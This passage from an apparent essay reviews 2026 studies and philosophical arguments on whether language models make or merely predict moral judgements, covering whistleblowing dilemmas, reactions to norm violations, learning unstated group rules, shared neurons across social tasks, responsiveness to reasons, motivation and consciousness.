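A low score can also mislead, because a model may be able to apply a moral principle but fail to present its answer as the test requires. In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), RIET Lab distinguishes whether a model's priorities match people's from whether it can work out what a moral commitment requires in practice. The lab tested twelve frontier models on the second ability, and they scored poorly. Follow-up experiments suggested that much of the problem was the required output format and the way the task was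 framed.

### What is right, what people do, and what the model says it would do

Researchers can separate a model's moral verdicts from its predictions of behaviour by asking for both. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), each prompt describes someone who witnesses a crime. The crime may be an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity. The mildest assault is a shove in a hallway, and the worst puts the victim in hospital with fractures. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The model answers yes or no to one of three questions: "Is it right to report it", "Do people report it" or "Do you report it".

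Wording each combination in several ways produced 1,296 prompts. The researchers gave each prompt three times to six models from 2024 or 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1. Much stronger models now exist.

On average, the models answered that reporting was right more than 90% of the time, but that people report only about half the time. The predictions about people depended heavily on how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the culprit. In one case, the witness's best friend is burgling a house. o3-mini answered that reporting him is right, because friendship shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act, but that people don't report him, because of loyalty. When asked what "you" do, the models answered much as they did when asked what is right.

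This rules out the simple explanation that these six models call an act right whenever they predict that people would do it. They could still be predicting what people would *say* is right. Most people would probably say that one should report a burglar, even if they would shield their own brother. In Cialdini and colleagues' terms, the experiment distinguishes the models' verdicts from predictions of descriptive norms (what people do), but not from predictions of injunctive norms (what people approve of).

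It would also help to ask the model, "Would most people say it is right to report it?" If its answer always matched its answer to "Is it right?", its verdicts could be predictions of public opinion, but a model whose own judgements matched the public's would give the same answers. If the answers sometimes differed, its verdicts would not just be predictions of majority opinion. They might still be predictions of what a minority would say, such as moral philosophers or the company that trained it. Since somebody would defend almost any verdict, verdicts alone can't settle whether a model makes moral judgements or predicts them.

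The paper calls the gap between the models' predictions and their own decisions inconsistent. That seems wrong, at least logically, because someone can expect most witnesses to protect a guilty friend and still be willing to report her own without contradicting herself. The paper's better criticism is that the models may give loyalty too little weight, particularly by the standards of cultures that emphasise duties to family. This is a moral criticism, and showing that people act out of loyalty is not enough to establish it.

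The experiment also provides little evidence of how accurate the predictions were. In a small check, four people assessed 80 of the scenarios, and the models' predictions correlated with their answers at more than 0.74. According to the paper, however, these people judged whether each case *should* be reported, which is a different question from whether people report such cases. They also disagreed with one another in 39% of cases.

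The models' own decisions may partly reflect how developers trained them to answer. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. The researchers compared versions of the open model OLMo with different further training, and found that this training and the model's size both affected the gap between "should" and "would". If raters reward high-minded answers, a model will learn to answer that it would report its best friend, whether or not it has anything like a commitment to justice.

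### Predicting how people react to wrongdoing

A model that distinguishes what people do from what they should do may still be wrong about how they treat someone who breaks a rule. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studies "metanorms", the norms that govern these responses. For example, a person can know that jumping a queue is wrong without knowing whether the others in the queue will shout, glare or do nothing.

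The NormReact dataset contains 450 descriptions of norm violations, which vary the violator's gender and how close the observer is to the violator. Human annotators labelled the emotions and behaviour they would expect in response. A model's two tasks are to predict how violators regulate their own behaviour and to predict how observers respond to them. Bicchieri, whose account of norms depends on what people expect of one another, co-wrote the paper.

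Rai and colleagues found that the six models they tested too often predicted punishment or disapproval where people expected observers to do nothing. The models also agreed less with people as the observer became more socially distant from the violator. The researchers conclude that such models portray a harsher social world than people do, which could distort their advice when mediating a conflict or simulating a policy's effects.

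One possible explanation is that these models confuse what observers should do with what they will do. But the six models in the whistleblowing experiment distinguished the two quite well, and often predicted that witnesses would stay silent. Another possibility is that disapproval is more common in writing than in life. People are more likely to write about a stranger who scolded a queue-jumper than about bystanders who said nothing. NormReact can't show which explanation is right, because it compares the models' expectations only with people's expectations.

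The results measure the models' predictions, so they don't show that the models judge violations too harshly. A model could predict that bystanders would shout at a queue-jumper and still judge shouting to be an overreaction. The errors still matter for anyone who hopes to derive moral verdicts from a model of minds. If the correct standard depended on what people would tolerate, these models would make a community look less tolerant than its members think it is.

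### Learning a rule that nobody states

The violations in NormReact are familiar ones, so a model can rely on its training data. Wynn and colleagues avoided this by inventing rules that the training data was very unlikely to contain. A newcomer model has to work out which habit gives it access to the other models' reasoning, and they don't explain why when they refuse to answer.

The experiments used 48 rules, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or beginning with the word "gramblix". The newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, and the two established members were copies of GPT-5-nano. Just giving the newcomer a record of past discussions didn't work. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed to follow the rules when it took Gemma's place.

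Wynn and colleagues therefore added components called normative modules, which use a language model to edit the newcomer's messages. The module based on theory of mind works as follows:

1. It compares the members' messages with the newcomer's and looks for something that only the members do.
2. It records its best guess at the rule and what it is still unsure about.
3. It estimates what each member believes the rule is, and whether that member seems to be teaching or enforcing it.
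4. It checks its previous guess for counterexamples and combines all this into a new guess.
5. It edits the newcomer's later messages to fit the new guess.

On six of the rules, the newcomer followed the rule 20.0% of the time when Qwen3 8B ran the module. With a simpler module, which inferred a rule from the transcripts without estimating anyone's beliefs, the rate was 2.1%. Adding an estimate of what the members thought about the newcomer raised the rate from 20.0% to only 21.1%, and required two more calls to the language model after each discussion.

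The difference between 20.0% and 2.1% is weak evidence that modelling minds helps. Results varied so much between rules that the standard error on the 20.0% was 14.8 percentage points. The instructions also differed. Those for the theory-of-mind module explained that the rule would involve surface features such as symbols and formatting, whereas those for the simpler module gave no such hint. (They also told the theory-of-mind module to ignore differences in length, although one of the six rules was to write fewer than 30 words.)

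Across all the rules, the most successful module edited the newcomer's message to resemble the members' messages, without estimating beliefs or stating a rule. It scored about 61%. This suggests that imitation works well when the rule is the members' only distinctive habit.

Wynn and colleagues then made imitation less useful by giving individual members habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule required a lightning bolt, but members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind module inferred that every message must contain all four. Modules that followed the true rule more often generally also copied more of the irrelevant habits. The theory-of-mind module and another that also used refusals copied somewhat less.

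Copying everything can be sensible if it has no downside, since a newcomer who isn't sure which habit matters can adopt them all. Children do this too, but a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that they copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. To see whether the models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module had information about the limit. A selective imitator would skip the sonnet and keep the emoji. But with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used in the modules, the newcomer's accuracy on the exam questions and its rule-following both fell by more than 50%.

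Wynn and colleagues conclude that current language models lack normative competence. Their evidence supports this for newcomers built on a 4-billion-parameter model, with modules running on GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B. The evidence is weaker for large models. Gemma 4 31B followed the rules about twice as often as either smaller model, so size helps. Some failures had little to do with norms. With one module, Qwen3 8B followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time but the equivalent rule about "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

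Normative competence differs from moral competence, since a newcomer who has it would follow a cruel rule as readily as a silly one. However, both require the skill of identifying which feature of a case matters. The newcomer must identify which feature of a message caused the refusal, just as someone judging the sperm-donation cases must identify which feature makes one of them wrong.

### Whether moral and social tasks share components

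All of these experiments compare answers, but researchers can also look inside a model. If a model used the same components to answer moral questions as it uses to infer beliefs, its moral verdicts might depend on the beliefs it infers, as people's do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested six open models on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. The models were Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large-123B.

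The researchers wrote questions in pairs that differ in one detail, which reverses the answer. In the belief task, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside it, and the model has to say whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. For each of the model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, they multiplied two numbers:

importance = (activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer

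A neuron scores highly if it responds to the detail and its response influences the answer. The paper then takes the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measures the overlap between tasks, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

Two of the nine social tasks overlapped by 8.6% on average, compared with 3.0% for a social task and a task from another domain. If each task had 2,000 important neurons, two social tasks would share about 317 of them, and a social and a non-social task about 117. Two random sets of that size would share about two neurons. So the social tasks share components in these models, although most of the neurons important for one task are not important for another.

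This doesn't establish how much moral judgement shares with belief attribution. The 8.6% is an average over all 36 pairs of the nine social tasks, which also cover emotions, goals, relationships and social etiquette. Only one pair combines moral judgement with belief attribution. The moral task may overlap mostly with the etiquette task, which uses the same format and asks whether an act is appropriate.

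Interfering with the neurons gave less certain results. The researchers set the neurons important for one social task to misleading values while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points when the second task was also social and by 2.0 points when it came from another domain. This difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, whereas the corresponding differences for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning were.

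Even complete overlap would not show whether a model makes moral judgements or predicts them, because the same neurons could help with either. Researchers could use the method to test this more directly by asking a model whether an act is wrong and, separately, whether most people would call it wrong, in cases where the two answers differ. If changing the neurons that matter for the second answer always changed the first, that would be good evidence that the model bases its verdicts on its estimate of public opinion.

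### Responsiveness to reasons

Philosophers disagree about what would make a model's verdicts count as judgements, but many of them start with responsiveness to reasons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide this into recognising reasons and acting on them. Someone who judges that dumping chemicals is wrong because it harms the family should change her verdict if she learns that nobody drinks from the stream and that the chemicals are harmless, but not if somebody merely rewords the question.

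Experiments can test this requirement, and older models often failed. National Affairs reports a study of moral dilemmas in which most language models were biased towards answering "no", so that rewording the question reversed their advice. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether Grace should report her colleagues and when asked whether she should keep quiet. People did not show this bias. The study traced it to the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The study appeared in 2025 and does not cover current models.

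Kilov, Hendy and colleagues assessed models' reasons as well as their verdicts. They scored models on whether they identified the morally relevant features of a case, how they weighted them, which reasons they gave, whether these added up to a coherent judgement, and whether they noticed missing information. On standard cases, six language models generally did better than people without training in ethics. But when the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several of the models did worse than people. The standard cases may have made the task too easy by including little except the relevant features. An observer in Grace's kitchen has to notice the label among everything else in the room.

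This kind of scoring needs someone to decide which features are relevant, and if another language model is the judge, we need to know that it is competent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by checking whether a model picks out the same features after changes that should make no moral difference. A model that treats Grace's carelessness as relevant should still do so if her name is Maria. But a model could consistently pick out the wrong features, so consistency is at best a necessary condition for competence. The testers still have to decide which changes make no moral difference.

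If a model passed every test of this kind, sceptics could still object that it was only predicting the judgements of a person who responds to reasons, and was therefore right whenever that person would be. This objection becomes less convincing as the cases become more varied and less familiar. To predict the person's judgement in a completely new situation, a model needs some way to work out which facts the person would count as reasons and how much weight the person would give them, which is much of what the person does in making the judgement.

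Making moral judgements would still differ from predicting them in cases where people respond to the wrong things. In Young's experiments, people blamed Grace more when her belief about the sugar was false, although her grounds were equally good either way. A model that accurately predicted ordinary people's judgements would reproduce this mistake. A model that avoided it, and could make the same correction in cases unlike any in print, would be doing more than predicting ordinary opinion. But testers can count this as a success only if they are sure that people are making a mistake, and they can't establish that by asking what most people think.

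*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models agreed with people about real-life dilemmas when most people agreed with one another, but did not capture the range of opinions when people were divided. The models' answers in the divided cases are poor predictions of what people think, but they might be fine as judgements, because someone with her own view does not normally vary her answers to match the split of opinion in a poll.

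### Motivation

A person can recognise a moral reason without caring about it. According to motivational internalism, such a person isn't making a sincere moral judgement, because anyone who really judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think an amoralist could know that murder is wrong and feel no inclination to avoid it. Psychopathic offenders may be a real example, if they can tell moral from conventional wrongs and are indifferent to both.

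If externalists are right, a language model could make moral judgements without any motivation, but if internalists are right, we need to know whether its verdicts affect what it does. The whistleblowing experiment seems relevant, since the models' decisions matched their views about what is right. But the models only said what they would do and didn't report anybody. A model, like a person, can say "I would report my best friend" without facing any consequences.

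A better test would let a model act. Researchers could give it access to email, evidence of a crime, and a task that it would fail if it reported the culprit. They could then check whether it reports the culprit in the cases where it said, in a separate conversation, that reporting was right. Wynn and colleagues' newcomer acts only to get better answers, so its behaviour doesn't show whether a moral judgement would change what it does.

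Even a model that acted on its moral verdicts might only be playing the role of a conscientious assistant. Whether it would still count as motivated by those verdicts depends on what motivation is. If being motivated just means tending to act in a certain way across many situations, even when that means giving up something else, then a sufficiently stable role would be enough. But models can adopt several moral outlooks, and if a short prompt can turn the conscientious assistant into a loyal accomplice, it is hard to say that the model itself has either motive.

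### Consciousness

Moral agency is the capacity to be morally responsible for one's actions, so it requires more than the capacity to make moral judgements. The two are connected because an agent who couldn't understand why an act was wrong would not usually be responsible for it. Some philosophers think that moral agency also requires consciousness, meaning experiences that feel like something.

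Carissa Véliz defends the requirement in "Moral Zombies" (2021). A zombie, in this philosophical sense, behaves exactly as a conscious person would but feels nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is.
2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything. Its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers attached.
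3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they cannot be moral agents.

Jen Semler takes the opposite position in "Moral Agency Without Consciousness". She considers the capacities that moral agency seems to require, such as acting and responding to moral reasons, and argues that an entity could have them without experiences. Her conclusion doesn't imply that any existing language model has these capacities.

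Véliz's first premise is too strong if it requires experience of the particular harm. A man can understand that it is wrong to deny women pain relief in childbirth, and people born unable to feel physical pain can know that hitting others is wrong. Véliz could reply that such people have suffered in other ways, such as through grief or fear, and understand pain by analogy. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether experience of suffering is necessary or is just how people usually learn that suffering matters.

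The second premise is the main point of disagreement. Suppose a system noticed every threat to the family by the stream, gave up its other goals to protect them and looked for ways to make amends when it failed. A defender of Semler could ask what a feeling would add to the system's grasp of the reasons, and a defender of Véliz could answer that nothing would matter to the system, however well it behaved. Both views are consistent with everything the system does, so observing more of its behaviour won't resolve the dispute.

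Someone could accept part of each view by separating judgement from responsibility. It may make little sense to blame or punish a system that cannot suffer or feel remorse, yet the system might still judge correctly, and for the right reasons, that Grace's colleagues are poisoning a family. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction. It concludes that current language models lack moral competence if that requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. On a weaker definition, which requires only the ability to identify and evaluate moral considerations and reach suitable judgements, whether they qualify depends on how they perform in tests.

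None of the four experiments from 2026 provides evidence about consciousness. Asking a model whether it feels anything would not help much, because it has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings and can produce similar ones. For the same facsimile problem in moral reasoning, Haas and colleagues propose testing models on new cases, which a model can get wrong if it relies on resemblance to familiar ones. This remedy doesn't work for consciousness, because nobody knows of an answer that a conscious system would give and a good imitation could not.
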